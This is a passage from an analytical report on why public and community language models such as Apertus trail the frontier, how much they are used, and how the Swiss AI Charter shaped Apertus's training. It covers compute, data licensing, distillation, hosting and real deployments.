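| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 0.8 times | 145.8 | Likely |
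| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 0.7 times | 146.5 | Likely |

The Chinese models in the table show that compute can't be the only cause. Apertus has no ECI score, but in its makers' own tests it did worse than Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 129.4. That probably puts it more than 16 points below Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which all used less compute than Apertus. At the top of the table, Grok 4 used over 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher, although DeepSeek had five more months to adopt new methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other labs had made.

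DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind the frontier at release, compared with 21 to 24 months for Apertus. A team that used Apertus's compute as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own would therefore have cut the lag by about two thirds. The size of the final training run explains at most the remaining third.

Part of DeepSeek's advantage comes from its architecture. Apertus is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. Given its training compute of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula implies that it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Apertus, with three quarters of the compute.

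But Apertus also trails dense models. Qwen2.5-72B is almost the same size and, according to Cloutier and colleagues, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so it used only about a quarter more compute. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the pretrained versions of both models on seven tests of factual knowledge, Qwen averaged 72.5 percent and Apertus 58.9. Qwen was ahead even on questions about Switzerland, by 72.7 to 60.2.

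### Compute for experiments

Developers also need a lot of computing power before the final training run begins. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 10 percent went to the final training of released models. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to things like trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. Comparisons of final runs leave this out, so they understate how much more compute the companies have than community and public developers.

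The Apertus team had less room to experiment. It tested most design choices on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It considered a mixture of experts but had not tested one enough to risk it in the main run. Late in training it switched to a less precise number format, which made training 26 percent faster, but had to switch back about 300 billion tokens later when the model's errors rose sharply. The team also had no time in its tight schedule to work out how the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, should vary with model size.

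The results suggest that the lack of these experiments hurt Apertus's performance. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus used almost nine times as much compute as the 8-billion version, yet after pretraining it averaged only 2 points more on the factual tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained 13.5 points between the same two sizes, and Qwen2.5 gained 14 between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Apertus's shortfall was smaller after later training. On MMLU, an exam of school and university subjects, the larger Apertus then led the smaller one by 9 points, compared with 15 for similar Llama models. A poorly chosen learning rate could have limited the larger model's gains, though the team has not shown that it did. Whatever the cause, a bigger final run with the same training methods might not have helped much.

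### What open data costs

A company can train on data it has licensed or simply downloaded, and keep what it used secret. A fully open project publishes its data, so it can't use anything whose owner forbids redistribution, and outsiders can check whether it respected copyright.

The Apertus team went further than most in limiting its training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers that may not collect their pages. The team checked these files as of January 2025 for the largest sites in its data and removed every page from sites that had blocked AI crawlers, including pages collected years before the owner objected. The removed pages contained about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages. The team also used only permissively licensed program code.

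Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that truly open models cannot use some data and that this affects their general capabilities. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, agreed but called the resulting gap in quality slight.

An experiment on small models supports Binaghi. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared two otherwise identical models, each with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. One was trained on a large web collection and the other on the same collection without the sites that had opted out. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8 percent and the other 42.5, which is no real difference. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6 percent. They think this is because other sites republish much of the same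 material.

Medicine was an exception. When the researchers continued training a model that had already been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, this time including the blocked medical sites, its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. Adding these sites made little difference to a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, so leaving out specialist sources may hurt models more as they get better.

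The finding that respecting opt-outs barely reduces general performance calls for some caution. Both models scored only 32 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so comparing them is a poor way to detect missing knowledge. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the result holds for larger models. Several of them also worked on Apertus and had an interest in the result. The experiment measured only the effect of respecting opt-outs, not the benefit of the books and databases that companies license or use without disclosing it.

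Licences also restrict the example conversations that teach a model to answer questions. The Apertus team trained its 8-billion-parameter model on a collection from Ai2, with and without the examples whose licences were too restrictive. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that filtering lowered the average score by 5.8 percent. The average of the 13 scores they list fell by 6.6 percent, almost entirely because of two versions of MMLU. On the stricter version, the score fell from 51 to 25 percent, the level of guessing. Losing some knowledge would be unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the filter probably removed examples that had taught the model how to format its answers. More examples with suitable licences could fix that.

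The data rules therefore seem to explain only a small part of the lag, except in specialist fields. Ai2's Olmo 2 32B also has public training data and less than half as many parameters as Apertus, but it scored 72 percent on MMLU after pretraining, against 65 for Apertus. About 40 percent of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, which lowers its scores on English tests. But Qwen2.5-72B also led Apertus by 77 to 58 on a multilingual version of MMLU.

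### Reasoning and agentic training

After pretraining, developers first train a model to imitate good answers. Since late 2024 they have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where such checks are possible. Agentic training applies the same idea to tasks with many steps. Developers have to build practice environments, such as a software project with a bug and a set of tests, and run the model through them repeatedly.

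Public projects adopted these methods late. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Apertus 1.0 came out a year later without any reinforcement learning of this kind, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues listed as future work. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version was the first to include it, 22 months after o1-preview. That delay is about as long as Apertus 1.0's overall lag.

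Ai2 coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the autumn of 2024, when it released Tülu 3. But in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert writes that the institute was too slow to react to reasoning models. It had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but released it in November.

These methods can improve a model a lot. The optional thinking mode in Apertus 1.5 raises the 8-billion-parameter model's results in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points. Among company-made models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 has an ECI score of 140.6, and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, scores 145.6. At the frontier's usual pace, a 5-point gain takes about four months.

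Lambert, who left Ai2 in mid-2026, judged that fully open recipes for this later training were about as far behind as they had ever been and were falling further behind. Lambert pointed to how quickly companies were improving agentic training and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on a weaker model's own attempts. This is an insider's impression, not a measurement, but it fits Olmo 3.1's results, which were good in mathematics and close to zero in agentic work.

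However, Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight models. A public team can evidently catch up in a skill that mainly needs good examples and automatic checks. Training agentic skills takes many more practice environments and far more computing time, and late adoption of this training is probably the main reason the gap is largest there.

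### Learning from stronger models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets developers skip much of the experimentation that the stronger model's developers had to pay for. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to Denain and Wu. Cloutier and colleagues cite distillation and reverse engineering as reasons companies' open-weight models catch up faster than they used to. By their count, open-weight models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, but less than five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agentic era.

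Public projects can't freely copy this approach, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. A company that keeps its training data secret may break that rule undetected, but a fully open project would reveal the violation when it published its data.

Open-weight models with permissive licences make better teachers for such a project, and Apertus 1.0 already used some. Five Llama and Qwen models wrote most of the answers that taught it which responses people prefer, which may also have passed on some of their values. But open-weight teachers are themselves behind the frontier. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out in April 2026. If a public team took six months to copy it perfectly, the copy would be about 11 months behind, half of Apertus 1.0's lag. However, a smaller model rarely matches the teacher it learns from.

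Distillation can also make small models out of large ones. The Swiss team used it to make Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models that the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) announced with version 1.5. These models are cheaper to run but don't bring Apertus closer to the frontier.

### Public supercomputers, alone and together

Apertus was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The team used up to 4,096 of them and estimates that it could repeat the run in about 90 days. Running all of Alps for a year at the same efficiency could deliver about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, but matching Grok 4 would take seven years.

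No public centre could do this in practice, because other scientists need the machine. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, acknowledged to Swissinfo that the allocation is debated. A year-long run would also leave no computing time for experiments. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a machine that could match the frontier today would fall far short of it in two years. The larger Apertus gained little from its size, so extra time on Alps would probably be better used for experiments and reinforcement learning than for a bigger final run. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement that Apertus is not about competing with private companies' frontier models.

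Countries could pool their machines instead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how new methods may let large companies train one model across several distant data centres, and national supercomputers could be linked in the same way. The gain would be limited, however. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so doubling a project's compute makes up for only about five months of growth. Splitting the work also wastes some compute. In tests of DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for a while before the sites combine their results, going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the compute by a third. Eight machines like Alps would thus do the work of about five, which makes up for one year of growth.

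Pooling would also bring together staff, experiments and text in more languages, which may matter more than the chips. The evidence that pooling helps is modest so far. The EU-funded EuroLLM 22B roughly matches Apertus 1.0 on MMLU at less than a third of its size, but it is no closer to the frontier.

### Volunteers' machines

Communities without a supercomputer could in principle train a model on thousands of ordinary computers connected over the internet. The main obstacle is connection speed, because in standard training every machine shares its corrections to the model after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

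DiLoCo lets each machine take up to 500 training steps before it shares anything, with only a small loss in quality. Developers can also have machines round the corrections they share to fewer digits, or send only the largest ones. Epoch concludes that such methods make much larger training runs over the internet technically feasible.

The runs are still small. In December 2025 the largest used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than Grok 4 and 10 to 100 times less than Apertus. One of them produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained on 1 trillion tokens. Epoch estimates it would score about 98 on the ECI, well below the 111 of Falcon-180B from 2023. Another company, Covenant AI, was training a 72-billion-parameter model on the largest active network, which had about one three-hundredth of the computing speed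 of a frontier data centre.

Such runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than the frontier. If both trends continued, they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that organizers can find enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak, it could have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what training GPT-4 took. That overstates what volunteers could achieve, because efficiency falls as more machines join. Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute for the same result. After that penalty, a network like Folding@home would be worth about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or half of what Apertus used. Epoch sees room for growth if people have a financial reason to join, as they do with Bitcoin, but still doesn't expect such runs to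 catch up this decade.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does, because much of the work is attempting problems, which each machine can do alone. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines, which together used four times as much compute as the machines updating the model. This is still a small precedent, because the company started from an existing model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on centralized hardware. But it suggests that volunteers could contribute most to the later stages of training, where public models are furthest behind.

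## How much these models are used

A model that trails the frontier by two years can still have users, because many tasks don't need the strongest model available. Nobody publishes a count of all AI use, so it is hard to tell how much people use community and public models. Researchers and companies instead report partial counts: tokens processed, downloads of model weights, visitors to a service, or organizations that run a model in their own systems. These counts can differ greatly. For example, one of the ten most downloaded small language models comes from a volunteer community, but hardly anyone chats with it.

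### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 300 models through a single interface. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. For each request, they could see which model the customer chose, how many tokens went in and came out, and the customer's billing country. They could not read the requests, so to learn what people used the models for, they relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25 percent of prompts.

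Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. The average over the whole period was lower, at 13.0 percent of weekly tokens for Chinese open-weight models and 13.7 percent for those from elsewhere. Closed models from outside China averaged 70 percent. The ten largest makers of open-weight models were:

| Maker | Based in | Tokens processed (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 14.37 |
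| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 5.59 |
| Meta | United States | 3.96 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | United States | 1.65 |
| MiniMax | China | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.18 |
| TNG | Germany | 1.13 |
| Moonshot | China | 0.92 |
| Google | United States | 0.82 |

All ten developers on the list are companies. The least known, TNG, is a consulting firm that makes derivatives of DeepSeek's models. Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative, the EuroLLM project and the two Emirati developers are not on the list, so each had fewer tokens than Google's 0.82 trillion.

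Many of OpenRouter's customers are software developers, so they are not typical AI users. Programming grew from 11 percent of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Each programming request tends to use many tokens, often more than 20,000 for input alone, because developers paste in large amounts of code. Among open-weight models, roleplay, such as interactive fiction, was the most common use, with about 52 percent of tokens.

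The public models are poorly suited to both uses. They are weakest at long programming tasks, and Apertus and EuroLLM were not designed for roleplay. Their strength is in smaller languages, but 83 percent of OpenRouter's tokens were in English. All languages outside the top five, including German, French and Italian, made up about 7 percent. A public model could be popular with translators in several countries and still not show up in these figures.

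In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's data to measure the popularity of open models. They considered its users and selection of models too limited, and its figures skewed toward models that have no API elsewhere. (An API lets other programs send requests to a model.) This skew should favor any public model OpenRouter lists, since few other hosts offer them, so their absence from the table is stronger evidence of low use than it first appears.

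OpenRouter's data also excludes models that people run on their own hardware. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models, a group that includes many public models, were losing share on the platform. They noted that total use of small models may still have grown, because these are the ones people most often run themselves.

The platform handles only a tiny part of the world's AI traffic. Google processed over 980 trillion tokens a month across its products in July 2025, according to Tunguz (2025), in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* At that rate, Google processed as many tokens in about three days as the whole OpenRouter study covered. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, was processing 2 trillion tokens a day that September. At that rate, it would have taken 17 days to process the combined 33.8 trillion tokens of the ten makers above.

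The one-third share therefore applies to OpenRouter, not to AI use in general. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue.

The share of open-weight models on OpenRouter rose further in 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put it at 69.1 percent for one week around the start of June. This isn't fully comparable with the earlier figure of one third, because it counts only tokens from models that OpenRouter's rankings list by name. Tunguz also notes that token use surges after each launch as developers try the new model. Still, the method alone can't explain a doubling in about half a year.

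Companies also took the lead during this growth. DeepSeek lost it to MiniMax and Moonshot in late 2025 and early 2026, and later launches by Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the ranking again. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives monthly figures from OpenRouter for the ten most used open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of the tokens for these models and Xiaomi had 27.2 percent, up from zero before it released its model the previous month. Developers on OpenRouter evidently switch quickly when a newcomer offers a strong model at a good price, so a lack of reputation can't explain why public models get so little of this traffic. Their lag in programming and agentic work is a more likely reason.

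### What a download records

Download counts for Apertus and Ai2's releases are far larger than any user count for these models. Swissinfo reports that Apertus passed 4 million downloads in its first year. GeekWire reports that Ai2 had more than 33 million by early 2026, across over 300 models and other releases.

But the number of downloads isn't the number of users. Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and share them. Lambert and Brand explain that it counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files from its servers. Much of this traffic is automatic. Software companies test their programs after every change, often on a fresh virtual machine that has to download everything again, including a language model if the program uses one. A team that makes 50 changes a day can generate 50 downloads a day, even if nobody reads the model's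 output.

Testers prefer small models because they load quickly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a tiny model Meta released in 2022. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

Pythia-160M, a community model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, more than three times as many as Apertus had after a year, and ranked eighth among language models with fewer than a billion parameters. EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 so that researchers could study how language models learn. Pythia-160M is far too weak to hold a useful conversation, so its downloads must come almost entirely from research and automated tests.

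Apertus's downloads are also concentrated in its small version. In October 2026, Swiss AI's Hugging Face page listed 699,000 downloads over the previous 30 days for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 and 8,180 for the 70-billion-parameter version, the strongest Apertus model. The small model had 85 times as many downloads, partly because it runs on a good laptop, while the large one needs a server with several expensive chips. Some of the difference probably also comes from automated systems.

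A model's download count leaves out other use. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer a million questions. Cloud providers also keep their own copies, and some developers get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Many people download compressed versions made by others, and Hugging Face credits those downloads to whoever uploaded them. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

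These errors can make download counts too high or too low, so the real number of Apertus users could be much smaller or larger than 4 million. Download counts are more useful for comparing models of similar size, because automated tests and private copies affect all of them.

### Public models' share of downloads

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent open language models. From August 2025 to late March 2026, they counted 14.8 million downloads of Ai2's models, compared with 8.6 million for IBM and 30.7 million for Nvidia. By this measure, Ai2 is a mid-sized American provider of open models, even compared with large companies.

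Ai2's models accounted for only roughly 1 to 2 percent of new downloads in the eight months covered by its figures. Total new downloads in those months were between about 770 million, the number Qwen and Llama alone gained from September to March, and about 1.7 billion, the number all tracked models gained in the year to March 2026.

Lambert and Brand's European figures cover only Mistral and Hugging Face, not Apertus. Apertus's 4 million downloads in a year equal about 0.2 percent of the 1.7 billion. The true share is probably smaller, because Apertus's year ended six months later and downloads of open models have been growing fast. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models got 4 million downloads in less than a day.

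Only a few public models appear on Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class. Besides Pythia, they include two large InternVL models, with 6.3 million and 4.1 million downloads, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built on Qwen models. No community, university or state trained any of the large models on these lists from scratch.

Longpre and colleagues sorted downloads by type of maker, and their results seem at first to contradict all this. They had access to Hugging Face's internal records, so they could clean the data more thoroughly than others. They counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, and for some analyses ignored any download of a model more than a year old, since most of those come from outdated software. For a sample of the most downloaded models, they found these shares:

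| Type of maker | Up to 2022 | 2024 | January to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 69.2% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual user | 16.5% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Community | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| University | 9.6% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofit | 4.7% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Models from communities, universities and nonprofits together made up 24 percent of downloads in 2025. But only about a fifth of all downloads that year were of models that generate text. The rest included models for generating images, recognizing speech, and sorting or searching documents. University and nonprofit models do well in some of these fields, where a small model is often good enough.

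The "community" category also means something different here. It appears to include groups such as lmstudio-community, which publishes compressed copies of other makers' models. Someone who downloads Llama or Qwen from such a group is using a company's model. The share for community and public language models was therefore certainly much lower than 24 percent. The data also end in August 2025, just before the release of Apertus.

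### Why a model needs a host

When a university publishes a model's weights, it releases a set of very large files. To talk to the model, someone has to load them onto suitable hardware and connect them to an interface. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. Olmo 3.1 32B Think takes up about 64 gigabytes, which is still more than most personal computers can hold in memory, though enthusiasts can run compressed versions.

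Almost everyone else depends on a host, meaning a company or institution that runs the model and offers access through a website or an API. Artificial Analysis lists no public API for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, but such listings can miss small hosts. It also lists none for the first Apertus 70B, which has had one since September 2025. Without a public API, a developer who wants to build a tutoring app on Olmo has to rent and maintain servers, but could use a better closed model with a few lines of code. Direct use is then mostly limited to researchers and hobbyists.

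In *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues argue that research institutions usually consider their work done once they have released a model's weights. Businesses and public offices still need an API, computing capacity that grows with demand, and ways to connect the model to their existing software, and no research lab is set up to provide these. Jourdan and colleagues work for AWS, Intel and Public AI, which supply such services, but the problem they describe is real.

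A commercial host has to reserve chips for each large model whether or not requests come in, so a model with few users costs almost as much to keep running as a popular one. Hosts therefore favour models that already have many users, and a new public model struggles to become popular without a host.

Apertus avoided this problem because its makers arranged hosting before the launch. Swisscom (2025), Switzerland's largest telecoms company, offered the model to its business customers from the first day. Everyone else could use the Public AI Inference Utility, which Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares to a water or electric utility. The Utility has a chat website and an API for developers. It runs on computers contributed by companies and public research centres in several countries, and has also hosted EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models. Hugging Face offers the service to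 developers on its own site, where it was free at launch.

### People who use the Public AI Inference Utility

The Utility is the best source of user numbers for public models, though its numbers are rough. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in its first week, in September 2025. There was worldwide press coverage that week, and many people probably tried the model once out of curiosity.

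Two months later, Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025) lists 1,534 active users, a number it describes as not very reliable. It doesn't define "active", so the figure could be daily, weekly or monthly. If it is comparable with the first week's figure, the Utility had lost nine in ten of its users. In the same notes, a volunteer who helped organize Swiss AI events reported that most people she had talked to had never heard of Public AI, and that audiences sometimes laughed when she promoted Apertus.

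Use seems to have recovered by the following summer. In June 2026, AWS (2026) said the platform served thousands of users a day. AWS supplies the Utility's servers and was promoting its own product, so it had no reason to understate use. The figure also covers every model on the platform, not only Apertus.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If we generously read "thousands" as 10,000 users a day and assume that nobody came back on a second day of the same week, the Utility would have had 70,000 weekly users, or 0.006 percent of OpenAI's number. Many people do return, so the real share is probably lower. The Utility would have to grow at least 170-fold to reach one percent, which is 12 million people.

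According to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), the team planned the launch to serve about 2,500 people at once, half the peak that Meta reportedly reached when it launched Llama 3. This required 24 GPUs in Zurich, which cost about $124,000 in AWS credits for three months. Traffic at the launch grew faster than expected, but the credits lasted far longer than planned. The team attributes this to using the chips efficiently and sending some requests to cheaper Intel processors. Lower demand than planned would also have made the credits last longer, and the November user count suggests that this happened.

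The cost was modest, at about $50 per simultaneous user over the three months at full capacity, and each place can serve many people who come at different times. At its current size, the Utility therefore lacks users more than computing power. Serving millions of people would cost far more, and the service is free to users and relies on donated computing time.

The Utility's numbers leave out Swisscom's business customers and people who run Apertus themselves. Since July 2026, Public AI has also offered a chat with the smaller Apertus 1.5 that needs no login, so its individual users are hard to count. A new chatbot from Current AI, a public-interest AI organization, may add more users. Current AI chose Apertus after comparing open-weight models on openness, governance, the origin of their data and their range of languages, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current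 AI’s new chatbot*. Neither Swisscom nor Current AI has published user numbers for Apertus.

### Organizations that run Apertus themselves

Oleg Lavrovsky, the community lead of Apertus, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments. There may be more, because the licence lets anyone use the model without telling its makers. A weekend prototype and a service for a whole government office can each count as one deployment.

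The best-documented case is the Swiss canton of Ticino, an Italian-speaking region whose administration uses Apertus to translate documents. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't send them to an outside company. The canton runs the software on its own hardware in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a plan to test the tool with about 100 employees who need translations daily and had asked for such a tool. The canton would then make it more widely available, starting with employees who handle confidential data. The tool was in service by July 2026, according to EPFL's *Building the next generation of open AI infrastructure* (Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke, 2026).

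Ticino also allows a rough estimate of how much text such a deployment processes. If each of the 100 employees translates 20 pages a day, and a page takes 2,000 tokens, counting the original, the translation and the instructions, the office would use 4 million tokens a day, or about a billion in a working year. If all 70 known deployments used as much, they would together process 70 billion tokens a year. On OpenRouter, Google ranked tenth among the makers of open-weight models with 820 billion. The number of pages is a guess, but it would have to be more than ten times higher for the deployments to match Google's total.

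Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, also runs Apertus on its own hardware. Its journalists use the model to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. They have also built a tool that searches years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament, so reporters can follow a politician's position over time and find where later actions contradict earlier words. Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke report that journalists use it to find stories that would otherwise take days of research. Bajour shares its tools with other newsrooms through a publishing network called We.Publish. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor there, said the outlet chose Apertus because it values openness and wants to know what it is building on.

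The Zurich agency Liip, by contrast, has kept Apertus out of client projects after testing it in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for residents' questions. Liip's main concern was faithfulness to sources, where Apertus trails commercial models. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads Liip's generative AI projects, told Swissinfo that the agency felt the model wasn't ready, and that it was too early to say how Liip might use version 1.5 with clients.

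He didn't blame the model for every mistake. In one test, the tool gave an inaccurate figure for Zurich's population partly because the search software failed to pick the most recent source. Companies that sell closed models usually provide well-tested search tools and other software with them, whereas Liip would have to adapt its own software to Apertus.

### Where public models get chosen

Confidentiality explains much of the difference between Ticino and Liip. Ticino's migration files have to stay in the canton's data centre, which rules out most closed models. ZüriCityGPT answers questions from public information, so Liip can use any commercial model, and Apertus had to compete with the best of them.

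Ticino could also have run Qwen or Llama in its own data centre, and both have stronger models of similar size, so local hosting alone doesn't explain why it chose Apertus. Apertus's language abilities seem to have made up for its weaker performance. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, the Ticino firm that often prefers Apertus for translation, said the migration office's needs almost perfectly matched the model's strengths. Apertus's record on copyright and data protection may also matter more to a government than to a private customer.

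Bajour fits this pattern only in part, because parliamentary transcripts are public and German is a large language. Like Ticino, it uses local hosting and wants to control its own tools. AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, likewise wanted to know exactly which data had gone into the model.

The kind of task probably matters as well, because a model that sometimes makes unsupported claims is much less of a risk when a trained person reads its work first. A translator can compare the result with the original, and a journalist can check the transcript before publishing. But someone who asks a city's chatbot about a permit may act on the answer without checking it.

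These cases are not a fair sample of everyone who tried Apertus. The accounts of Ticino and Bajour come largely from EPFL, which helped to build the model, and from a firm that works with it extensively. Few articles cover organizations that test a model and then drop it, so there are probably more decisions like Liip's than have been published. The successes are still plausible, because the tasks rely on the model's known strengths and are less affected by its weaknesses. Courts, hospitals and public offices across Europe commonly handle confidential documents in several languages. If more of them run AI on their own machines, public models could gain many users whom neither OpenRouter nor Hugging Face would count.

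### The upper limit on their share

The available figures can't be used to put a limit on community and public models' share of all AI use, because nobody can count what people run privately. The Utility's 0.006 percent excludes use of these models through any other route, and download shares exclude closed models. OpenRouter's table is more useful here because it measures open and closed models in the same unit, although it covers only one platform, which is popular with developers.

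OpenRouter data give only a fairly loose upper limit on the combined share of use for community and public models. Open-weight models from outside China averaged 13.7 percent of weekly tokens, and models from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, TNG and Google accounted for more than half of that. Public models from outside China shared the remainder with models from Nvidia and Microsoft and the many that hobbyists adapt for roleplay, so their combined share was probably no more than a few percent.

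Each community or public developer, including Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative, had less than about 0.8 percent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025. None was among the ten leading makers, and Google, in tenth place, had 0.82 trillion tokens. The top ten together had 33.8 trillion, about a third of the total, so the total must have been roughly 100 trillion or more.

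## Whether these models express different values

A public provider adds to the variety of values in AI only if its model answers differently from other models. Having its own rules is not enough, because training may fail to instil them, and two different sets of rules can produce the same answers. Apertus is the best case for checking this because its makers published the rules, the training data and a score for how well the model follows the rules at each stage of training.

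### The Swiss AI Charter

The Apertus team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles for how the model should answer, and released version 1.0 in August 2025. The charter is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say it is based on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, federalism, consensus and respect for several languages and cultures.

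Much of the charter would suit any company's chatbot. Under its rules, answers should be helpful, harmless and honest. The model should separate facts from speculation, refuse dangerous requests, send people to a doctor or lawyer when they need one, and make clear that it is an AI.

The Swiss character is clearest in Article 7, on collective decisions, which says the model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions to central ones, and gradual change to abrupt change. Under Article 3, it should avoid taking sides too soon, and Article 9 covers effects on future generations. Some of these are political positions. A voter who wants a national government to act fast and override local objections would disagree with Article 7's preferences.

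### From charter to training

The team used Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which an AI model judges answers against written principles. In the first stage, where Apertus learned to imitate good answers, only 226 of about 4.2 million examples were questions and answers based on the charter, or about one in 18,500.

The charter mattered more in the next stage, which trained Apertus to prefer some answers to others. The team had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B pick out controversial prompts, where a person's ideology would affect the answer, such as whether parents may withdraw children from parts of the curriculum. Its choices matched volunteers' labels 73 percent of the time. The volunteers agreed in only 66 percent of pairs, so people also disagree about which prompts are controversial. After adding prompts from two other collections, the team had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537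 others. It scored answers against the charter only for the controversial prompts. For the rest, it used a ready-made scoring model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, although the candidate answers included one from a Qwen model playing a character based on the charter.

Five Llama and Qwen models then answered each controversial prompt, sometimes playing an invented person and sometimes a character based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own. Qwen3-32B received the full charter with each answer and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The team turned the ratings into a reward:

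reward = share of Apertus's own ten answers that rated no higher

An answer that rated at least as high as nine of the ten earned 0.9, and training made highly rewarded answers more likely.

To check the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers worse step by step, with wrong facts, typing errors, missing parts or faulty logic, and tested whether the ratings fell. This check can show that the judge rates bad answers lower, but not that it rates a consensus-seeking answer above an equally well-written partisan one, as the distinctive parts of the charter require.

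The team's recommended system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, also includes a summary of the charter. A host can edit or drop these instructions.

### What Swiss residents approved

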